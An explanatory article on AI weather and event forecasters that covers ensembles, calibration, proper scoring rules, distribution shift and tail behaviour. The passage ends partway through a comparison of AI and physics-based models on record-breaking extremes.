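# Generative forecasters in high-stakes decisions: calibration, distribution shift and accountability

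## What is a generative forecaster, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A generative forecaster is a learned model that takes in present information and samples possible futures, or states probabilities for them. A conventional forecast gives a single value, such as a high of 38°C in Paris tomorrow. A generative forecaster might give fifty versions of tomorrow's weather, or a 12% chance that the temperature passes 40°C. The single value is nearly always wrong by some amount, and an official deciding whether to open cooling shelters needs to know how large that amount might be. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in measuring its current state grow into large ones within days. *Generative forecasting with joint probability models* (Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi, 2025) presents generative models as a response to this limit, since they learn a distribution over the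 ways a chaotic system could plausibly evolve and don't have to pick one.

Such models already inform decisions that affect lives and money. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blends that guide its forecasts of storm track and intensity. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the agency's forecasters followed DeepMind's model closely ahead of Hurricane Isaias, which struck the southeastern United States as a major storm in October 2026. They predicted a Category 2 hurricane from the first advisory, while many physics-based models (which solve equations of motion and energy) predicted a weaker storm on a different track.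 Outside weather, hedge funds have been the quickest to buy such forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of Mantic, a British start-up that forecasts world events, use its system in trading decisions, and that the company has also worked for the British government.

This kind of reliance raises three problems. The first is calibration, or whether events given a 12% chance happen about 12% of the time. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which people use it. A model that was well calibrated under the old conditions may not be under the new ones. The third is accountability. A simulated future passes from a developer to a public agency, then to the specialist who blends it with other guidance and the official who orders an evacuation. When it misleads, it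 may be unclear which of them must answer for the harm. These problems tend to occur together. For example, people most want a trustworthy probability during a record heatwave, when conditions are least like the training data.

### How a model produces an ensemble

Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast shows the mechanism plainly. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. A forecast starts from two global snapshots of the atmosphere, the current one and the one twelve hours earlier. The program draws a field of pure random noise and passes it repeatedly through a neural network, which takes both snapshots into account and refines the noise a little each time, until the result gives a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. This technique,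 diffusion, also underlies many image generators. The new state then becomes an input for the next step, and after thirty steps the model has produced one complete fifteen-day future. In symbols,

$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^{0},X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^{t}\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2}),$$

where $X^t$ is the global weather at step $t$ and $T$ is 30. Fresh noise leads to a different future from the same starting point. Price and colleagues used fifty at a time in their tests; each takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip, and many chips can work in parallel.

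The set of futures is called an ensemble, and each future is a member. The forecast probability of an event is the fraction of members in which it happens. If 6 of 50 members have Paris above 40°C on Thursday afternoon, the probability is 12%. Because each member is a whole course of weather rather than a separate guess for each place, the same counting works for events that span several days or places, such as three hot nights in a row or a heatwave in London and Paris on the same day. The spread of the members also indicates how uncertain the forecast is. GenCast's members showed a wide range of tracks for Typhoon Hagibis a week before it reached Japan in October 2019, but the tracks were close together a day before landfall.

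A single "best" forecast loses most of the information about the range of possible outcomes. Earlier AI weather models were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes a model toward the average of all possible futures. If fifty possible futures each put a storm in a different place, their average is a blurred pattern that doesn't resemble any actual weather.

Counting members gives only an estimate of the model's probability. With 50 members, the estimate can change only in steps of 2 percentage points, and chance alone moves a 12% estimate by about 5 points from one batch of members to the next. An event to which the model gives a 1% chance will be missing from all 50 members about 60% of the time, so its absence doesn't show that it is impossible. More members make the estimate more precise. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, and *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes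 a European model that can generate as many members as the available computing allows. But extra members can't correct the model's probability if it is wrong. If a model gives 12% to an event that happens a third of the time, a million members will still give about 12%.

A generative forecaster can also produce varied forecasts without diffusion. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), by Alet, Price and colleagues, introduced FGN (functional generative network), which Google distributes as WeatherNext 2. FGN feeds 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network. This in effect adjusts the network's parameters, so each draw gives a slightly different model and forecast. Because FGN doesn't have to refine each forecast repeatedly, it produces a fifteen-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, although it is a larger network and moves in steps of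 six hours instead of twelve. Alet and colleagues also trained four versions of the network from different random starting points and divided the ensemble among them. The random numbers represent chance in the weather itself, as far as the model can capture it, while differences between the four versions represent uncertainty left by the finite training record. Google lists 64 ensemble members for the public version and now recommends a successor, WeatherNext 3, for new projects. WeatherNext 3 keeps the FGN design and, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), adds live satellite images and readings from weather stations.

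The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the other leading system, AIFS ENS. It went into operation alongside ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and a second version followed in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* gives two reasons why its 51 members differ. Fifty of them start from slightly altered estimates of the current atmosphere, because nobody knows its exact state. Noise inside the network also varies all 51 as the forecast advances, because the forecast would be uncertain even if the starting state were known exactly.

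### Language-model forecasters and simulated people

Language-model forecasters take on questions for which no archive of gridded data exists, such as whether a strait will reopen to shipping or a legislature will pass a bill. They use the same general-purpose large language models that power chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they therefore work from the news much as a human forecaster does and need no special training on the subject of the question.

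One well-documented example is the AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Several agents, each a language model with a search tool, work independently on the same question. Each agent chooses what to look up, uses the results to guide further searches, and ends with a probability. A supervisor agent then reads all their reasoning, identifies where they disagree, runs more searches to settle those points, and gives a combined estimate. A statistical correction adjusts that estimate to produce the final forecast.

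Although the agents' answers resemble an ensemble, each one is already a probability, whereas a GenCast member is a single future in which Paris either does or does not pass 40°C. We can therefore estimate a probability by counting members, but not by counting agents. If ten agents return values between 5% and 15%, the spread shows how much the method varies from run to run, perhaps because different searches turned up different articles.

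The user usually sees one number with an explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it is that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Five minutes later the system answered 7%, with reasons that included the two hundred or more viruses that cause colds. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars, while one from a group of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. That price difference is a good part of why use of such systems is spreading.

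Learned simulators of people and institutions form another family. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the architecture of a language model to continue a sequence of diagnoses instead of a text. Its developers trained it on records of 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. Given one person's past illnesses, it can sample many possible future histories, covering more than 1,000 diseases and up to twenty years, and a doctor or health planner could count how many of them contain a heart attack. In a simulated public, a language model answers a survey question in the role of many respondents, and an analyst tallies the answers. Simulated markets generate artificial series of prices or orders, from which a bank can calculate how often a portfolio loses more than a set amount.

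### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

All these systems produce probabilities, which can only be checked over many forecasts. The 12% forecast for Paris was not wrong if the temperature stayed at 39°C, nor if it reached 41°C. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability $p$ occur with relative frequency $p$. To test this, one groups forecasts of similar probability, such as those near 10% or near 20%, and compares each group with how often the events happened. Weather models supply thousands of cases a day, but a question about colds in 2040 resolves once, after fourteen years, so any trust in the 7% forecast has to come from the system's record on other questions.

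For quantities such as temperature, the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Ensembles allow a finer test, which ranks the 50 members from coldest to hottest and records where the observed temperature falls among them. In a well-calibrated ensemble, each of the 51 possible positions is equally likely, so the observation should lie above every member about one time in 51, and below every member equally often. If it falls outside the ensemble's range much more often than that, the ensemble is too narrow and therefore overconfident. An ensemble can also be too wide. Lang and Magnusson report that for a range of upper-air variables, the spread of AIFS ENS is larger than its typical error, which makes the forecasts less confident than they could be.

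A forecaster can have good coverage over a whole year but bad coverage on the days that matter. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore test tail calibration separately. They check whether extremes occur as often as forecast and whether the sizes of those that occur fit the forecast distribution.

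A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use for making decisions. In a town where rain falls on 60 of 200 days, the base rate, or long-run share of wet days, is 30%. A flat forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of those days. A sorting forecaster is also perfectly calibrated if it gives 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. A roofer who opens up a roof only when the forecast chance of rain is below 20% would never work with the flat forecaster, but would work on 150 days with the sorting forecaster and get caught by rain on 15 of them.

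The two differ in sharpness, which is how far the probabilities move away from the base rate toward 0 or 100% or, for a quantity, how narrow the range of forecast outcomes is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast and can be measured before anything happens, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and events. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed the principle, since adopted by most of the field, that a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can make any forecast sharp by being overconfident.

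### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters need a single number with which to compare systems, and the oldest in common use is the Brier score,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability for occasion $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 12% forecast for Paris scores 0.0144 if the temperature stays below 40°C and 0.7744 if it does not.

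The square is there for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term is the same whatever the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because if the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of zero has 0.30. Training or paying forecasters by absolute error would therefore reward forecasts more extreme than the true probability.

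In the rainy town the flat forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 and the sorting forecaster's is 0.09. The equation explains the gap, because when a forecast is calibrated only $p(1-p)$ remains, and that shrinks as $p$ moves toward 0 or 1. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows more generally that, among forecasts that are calibrated in a suitably strict sense, minimising the score is equivalent to maximising sharpness.

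A forecaster can score well without being calibrated. Suppose an overconfident forecaster rounds the sorting forecaster's 90% up to 100% and its 10% down to zero. It is wrong on 20 days out of 200, for a Brier score of 0.10, which is far better than the flat forecaster's score and barely worse than the sorting forecaster's. Yet rain fell on 15 days for which it had given no chance of rain. The score does not show this, though it is what matters to someone whose losses on such a day would be ruinous. Wessel and colleagues therefore report calibration alongside their scores. A decision-maker may want the narrower property of decision calibration, which means that the loss a forecast leads one to expect from a decision matches the loss incurred.

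The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $y$ is the observed temperature, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for a single threshold, and the integral adds these scores up over all thresholds. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. For example, suppose an ensemble has three members, at 36, 38 and 40°C, and the observed temperature is 39°C. The members miss by 5/3°C on average, and half the average distance between two independent draws is 8/9°C, so the CRPS is the difference,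 about 0.78°C. A single forecast of 38°C would have a CRPS of 1°C.

CRPS is also how FGN and AIFS ENS learn. During training each model produces only two members at a time, and FGN's loss for such a pair works out to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr).$$

This penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. If a model always produced two identical members, its penalty would be the full size of every miss. A model that spread its members far too widely would also do badly, since two independent draws would often both land far off on the same side. Over millions of examples, the average penalty is lowest when the members spread as widely as the weather itself varies from similar starting points.

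That holds for weather like the weather in the training data.

### Distribution shift

Training gives a model many pairs of inputs and outcomes: this state of the atmosphere, then that one. Write the inputs as $x$ and the outcomes as $y$. How often each pair turns up depends on two things,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

namely how common the inputs are and how the inputs lead to outcomes. Distribution shift is a change in either, or both, between training and use.

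In the rainy town, suppose the sorting forecaster works from the morning sky, giving a 90% chance of rain when it is overcast and 10% when it is clear. The next year has 150 overcast mornings instead of 50. If rain follows each kind of sky as often as before, only the inputs have changed. There are 140 wet days, and the sorting forecaster remains calibrated, while the flat one, still giving 30%, is now badly off. Suppose instead that the mornings look just as they did in the first year, but rain now follows only 60% of the overcast ones. The sorting forecaster's 90% is then too high, and no one could tell this from the morning skies alone.

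The first case is easier than most real ones because the forecaster had seen plenty of overcast mornings. A case unlike anything in the training data is out of distribution. The model has to extrapolate, so its past calibration is weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be there. Weather shifts tend to be changes in the inputs. The intense El Niño of 2026, for example, brought a record number of hurricanes to the Pacific but didn't change the laws by which air and water move. Language-model forecasters face a similar problem when people ask them new kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test in which the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one party wins the election, how likely is a market crash?) than on ordinary ones.

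In medicine and markets, the link between inputs and outcomes can change as well. After a new drug comes into use, the same diagnosis can lead to a different outcome. Delphi-2M was trained on British data and tested, without adjustment, on 1.9 million people in Denmark, where the mix of illnesses and the way doctors treat and record them may differ. In markets, the forecasts themselves can change the link. Alur and colleagues note that once AI forecasters are widely available, trading on their output may make later prices harder to predict.

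The two kinds of shift also become visible at different times. An unusually warm ocean shows up in the data on the day of the forecast, so an agency can treat that day's probabilities with more caution. A change in how inputs lead to outcomes shows up only in the outcomes, after people have already acted on the forecasts.

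## Why can a forecaster that fits the past be wrong about new conditions?

A model can pass the checks described so far and still give bad probabilities when conditions change, mostly because of five weaknesses. All five are present beforehand, but they do little harm in familiar conditions and are easy to miss.

### A good average score can hide a bad tail

Training searches for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average score over $n$ past cases,

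$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(F_{\theta,x_i},y_i),$$

where $F_{\theta,x_i}$ is the forecast distribution for inputs $x_i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as the CRPS. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, give the conditions under which this recovers the true probabilities. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce them exactly, and there must be enough data. Real forecasting problems rarely meet both conditions. Training then settles on a compromise, in which each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the record. In forty years of daily data, ordinary days contribute thousands of terms to the sum and a once-in-a-decade heatwave contributes a handful.

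The Brier score's penalty for misjudging a rare event can be very small. Stating $p$ when the true chance is $q$ adds $(p-q)^2$ to the expected score, and a higher score is worse. If a flood has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster that gives it no chance adds only one millionth to its expected score. Giving rain a 30% chance when the true figure is 35% adds 2,500 times as much, although hardly anyone would act differently because of that error.

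Other proper scores have the same weakness. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that two forecasts can get nearly the same expected score however much their tails differ. For example, a forecast could put 99.999% of its weight on the true distribution and the rest on one with far larger extremes. Its expected score would be almost the same as the true distribution's, but the second distribution would determine nearly everything it predicts about the most extreme outcomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and concludes that there is no benefit in using proper scores to decide whether a forecast has the right tail.

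A more flexible network doesn't solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to British wind speeds, from simple formulas to a generative network, and none gave calibrated probabilities for extreme winds. Developers also can't easily check forecasts of extremes afterwards. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

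Removing extreme cases from a forecaster's training data may barely change its average accuracy. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the weather model FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones. Its accuracy for global weather stayed about the same, but it could no longer forecast the strongest storms.

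### Squared error produces the average future

A short calculation shows why models trained on squared error tend toward an average. If the forecast is a number $a$, the expected squared error for inputs $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2\mid x]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]-a\bigr)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $a$, so the best choice of $a$ is the conditional mean, the average of everything that could follow from $x$. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a port with winds of 40 metres per second, and otherwise turns away, leaving the port with winds of 10. The best forecast by this measure is 19 metres per second, a speed that occurs in neither case, and a harbour master who closes the port at 30 metres per second gets no warning.

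This would mute extremes even with unlimited training data. The variance of the outcomes splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr],$$

and conditional-mean forecasts have only the first. They vary less than the outcomes do, and the difference is the part that nobody could predict from the inputs. If forecasts account for 64% of the variance in a normally distributed temperature, their standard deviation is 0.8 times that of the temperature itself. The temperature rises more than two standard deviations above its average on 2.3% of days, but the forecasts do so on only 0.6%. The gap widens at longer range, where less of the outcome is predictable.

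Position errors also contribute to the smoothing. If a model forecasts 10 mm of rain in one grid cell and the rain falls in the next, squared error counts the mistake in both cells, for a total of 200. With a forecast of 5 mm in each cell, the total would have been 50. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, identify this double penalty as one reason single-forecast AI models tend to produce smooth fields.

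Sampling models such as GenCast and AIFS ENS avoid this averaging, as Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. An alternative that takes less computation is to run a single-forecast model many times with slightly different inputs. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) built 50-member ensembles this way from three such models, using four methods of disturbing the inputs. The choice of model mattered more than the method, and the ensembles performed worse than both AIFS ENS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Varying the starting state probably can't restore variability that training has removed.

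Sampling models still have to learn how wide the spread should be, which is difficult because the record contains only one outcome for each past situation and the atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state. In effect, the network estimates the range of outcomes by pooling situations it treats as similar. A mild westerly wind over France in March has thousands of near matches, but a record heatwave has few, so the network bases the heatwave's spread largely on milder cases. That spread will be too narrow if severe heat is harder to predict.

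### Spread leaves out the model's own mistakes

An ensemble shows how uncertain the future is if the model is right. The chance that the model is wrong is a separate matter. Let $\theta$ range over all versions of a model that fit the past about equally well. The total variance of an outcome is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\theta]\bigr).$$

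The first term is the average spread within a version, and the second is the disagreement between versions. An ensemble from one trained network reflects only the first term, however many members it has. Training several networks, as FGN's developers did with four, captures some of the second term. If every version lacks a process that matters in the new conditions, neither term includes the resulting error.

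A toy example shows how much this can matter. A model's forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which was correct in the conditions it learned from, but the true mean has since moved to 1. In Paris, this could be a forecast centred on 36°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, on a day when the true centre is 38°C. The model's 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. The share of outcomes that fall inside it is now

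$$\Phi(1.645-1)-\Phi(-1.645-1)=\Phi(0.645)-\Phi(-2.645)\approx 0.74,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. Nearly all the misses are on the hot side. The chance of exceeding 2, which is 40°C in Paris, is $1-\Phi(1)$, or about 16%, while the forecast gives 2.3%. About one member in an ensemble of 50 would pass 40°C, when about eight should.

The error grows further out. The last column below gives the occurrence ratio (extreme events observed divided by extreme events forecast) expected over many such days.

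| Threshold | In Paris | Forecast probability | True probability | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38°C | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 40°C | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 42°C | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 44°C | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 43 |

The problem can't be seen in the ensemble, because its spread is the same as before. Coverage over a whole year would also show little, because it is still about 89% if the shift affects one day in twenty. Shifts toward heat are already happening. Messori and colleagues note that weather records are now broken much more often than they would be in a stable climate.

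Physics-based ensembles can be wrong in the same way. Their developers represent part of the model's error by varying the approximations for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. But developers can only vary what they know to be uncertain.

### Errors compound when a model runs on its own output

From the second of its thirty steps onward, GenCast takes its own output as input. Training often covers one step at a time, with every input taken from the reanalysis. In use, a small error in one step produces a state slightly unlike any in the reanalysis, and the next step starts from there. If each step adds an error $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$, the total after $T$ steps is

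$$e_T=\delta\,\frac{a^{T}-1}{a-1}.$$

With $a=1.1$, the error after thirty steps is 164 times $\delta$. Some of this growth is realistic, since small differences in the real atmosphere also grow, and a good ensemble should spread out at the same rate. But $\delta$ is an error the model introduces, and it may get larger as the states become less like the training data. Physics-based models also run on their own output, but their basic equations still hold for states that have never occurred.

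Developers can train a network over several consecutive steps, so that it learns from inputs containing its own errors. They trained the single-forecast models GraphCast and FuXi this way, on forecasts of up to three and thirteen days respectively. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of this training when it uses squared error. Small weather features become unpredictable within days, and a network can then lower its squared error by smoothing them away. Training meant to reduce compounding errors can therefore make the network underestimate extremes again.

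### Agreement between similar models is weak evidence

When several models give the same forecast, it is tempting to treat each as a separate witness. Suppose $K$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, with correlation $\rho$ between any two. The error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging ten models with unrelated errors would cut the error variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models cuts the variance only to 82% of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 80%.

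AI weather models probably have highly correlated errors, because most of the leading ones learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. If ERA5 understates heavy rain in some region, the models trained on it will tend to understate it too. Most global tests also treat ERA5 as the truth, so they may not reveal the shared error. Messori and colleagues report that conclusions about tropical cyclone intensity can reverse when researchers replace ERA5 with best-track data, the storm histories that specialists compile after the event.

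In the FourCastNet experiment, Sun and colleagues trained five networks on data that excluded strong cyclones, each from a different random starting point. They ran each network from 51 estimates of the atmosphere before Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023. All 255 forecasts had the storm weakening at first and never becoming nearly as strong as it did, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of confidence would have been badly misled.

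The same caution applies to language-model forecasters, since ten agents built on one language model all depend on the same training text. For weather, a physics-based model is a better check because more of its errors have separate causes. But a disagreement between models doesn't show which is right, and many physics-based models were wrong about Hurricane Isaias.

### The missing butterfly effect

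In AI weather models, very small errors grow too slowly, which affects how far the models' spread can be trusted. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. A slight error in the wind can change how a thundercloud develops within hours, and the cloud then affects larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits forecasting in principle, because each further reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by less. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig first showed that they grow much more slowly in AI models.

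In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained some networks to forecast and others to "backcast", or predict the past, using the same data in reverse order. They did this with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather; a simplified climate model; and Lorenz 96, a set of equations used as a miniature atmosphere. Backcasting should fail because friction and mixing wear away small differences over time, so running the process backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 remained skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Neither the forecasts nor the backcasts showed the butterfly effect.

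Lorenz 96 allowed a cleaner test, because the researchers could control exactly what each network learned from. Their version has 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale motion. They trained twelve networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, half on the slow variables alone and half on all 264. Training snapshots were ten, five or one of the small steps used to solve the equations apart. For each combination of variables and snapshot spacing, they trained one network to forecast and another to backcast.

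The networks given the coarsest data, with only the slow variables at the longest interval, behaved much like real AI weather models. They forecast accurately and backcast with skill, but lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. The networks given all the variables at the shortest interval did show this effect and their backcasts diverged, as the physics requires, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Over a single step, forecasts and backcasts were about equally accurate in all but one of the six pairs. Large differences appeared only when the networks ran on their own output.

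The weather model Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. Its developers released four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately without retraining it. At shorter steps, tiny disturbances grew faster and behaved more like those in a physics-based model, but the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the hourly one.

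Coarse training data may explain both the missing butterfly effect in AI weather models and much of their surprising accuracy. ERA5 data come from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and AI models usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart, so the training data lack most of the fast, small motions through which errors spread. A network can still learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but it doesn't reproduce the rapid error growth they cause. In the Lorenz 96 system, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on coarse data than in the true system.

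The Lorenz 96 result is good evidence for this, since the networks differed only in their data. The Pangu-Weather result is less clear, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day and some of its lost skill may come from ordinary compounding of errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found unphysical behaviour at high latitudes in the versions with short steps, and they don't claim that the fast error growth is the true butterfly effect.

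The finding means that a learned model's ensemble spread is not an independent physical estimate of how far the forecast could go wrong, because much of it comes from noise whose effect training has tuned to past errors. Users have good reason to trust the spread in the kinds of situation where people have checked it against outcomes, and less reason elsewhere. These models are also poor at estimating how much forecasts would improve with better observations, because they would overstate the benefit of removing very small errors.

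AI weather models can miss the rapid growth of tiny disturbances, but this does not mean that today's ensembles are too narrow. Real errors in the starting state are much larger, and the AI and physics-based models responded alike to large disturbances. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also held the random noise fixed in their diffusion model, which removes the main source of spread in a system like GenCast. Chen and colleagues left the noise on and compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS ENS and two other models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, over five days from a single date in June 2021. The AI ensembles spread realistically across thousands of kilometres but fell short of the rapid early growth at small scales, most clearly in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. AIFS ENS also spreads too widely for some upper-air variables, whereas a missing source of error growth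 would tend to make the spread too narrow.

Researchers do not yet know whether the missing growth helps explain failures on unprecedented weather, or how it affects probabilities several weeks ahead, which depend more on how disturbances grow.

### Weather that is new to a place may be familiar to the model

A town's heaviest rain on record can still be within a global model's training distribution, because the model learns from the whole planet and similar storms obey the same physics wherever they occur. Sun and colleagues call it extrapolation when a model learns about extreme rainfall from weaker events in the same place, and translocation when it learns from events at least as strong elsewhere. They call a locally unprecedented event a regional gray swan if the training data include events at least as strong elsewhere, and a global gray swan if they include none anywhere.

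Experiments give direct evidence of translocation, in which a model forecasts an event new to one region by learning from similar events elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from FourCastNet's training data, the model kept some skill for the strongest storms there, presumably because it had learned from storms in other basins. A later test used Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024, which GraphCast forecast well. After Sun and colleagues retrained GraphCast with rainfall in similar storms elsewhere capped near Dubai's old record, its forecast for the event fell almost to the cap.

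Weather that breaks a local record isn't necessarily new to a global model. As the climate warms, many places will get weather that was once typical of somewhere else, and a global model may handle it well. But this depends on the dynamics being similar, and similar values aren't enough. When FourCastNet was trained without strong tropical cyclones, its data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low. Those storms form by a different process, and they didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. A case can also be new if every variable is within its usual range but the combination has not occurred before.

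FourCastNet and GraphCast also give single forecasts, so these experiments show that a model can produce a locally unprecedented event, but not whether a generative forecaster would give it the right probability. Some results are encouraging for extremes that the record does cover. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational AI ensembles had a larger relative advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe.

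Extrapolation beyond the range of the training data is more doubtful, though some evidence is encouraging. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a generative model, StormGen, whose developers withheld a range of long and intense storms from its training. It still produced many storms in that range. This could help an engineer who needs plausible storms to test a drain. Forecasting is harder because it requires the right probability that such a storm will arrive on a particular day.

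## How do AI weather models perform on record heat and severe storms?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) found that a leading physics-based forecast beat three AI models on record heat, cold and wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) found that two AI models beat a leading physics-based ensemble on record heat. Both results can be right, because the first study tested AI models that give a single forecast and the second tested generative ones. But the two groups also disagree about how to judge a forecast of an extreme event, which affects the evidence on storms and rain as well.

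### Single forecasts of records

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on events outside their training data. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, roughly the models' training period. Any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells, often for several days running.

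The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were compared with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, with the largest gap at short range.

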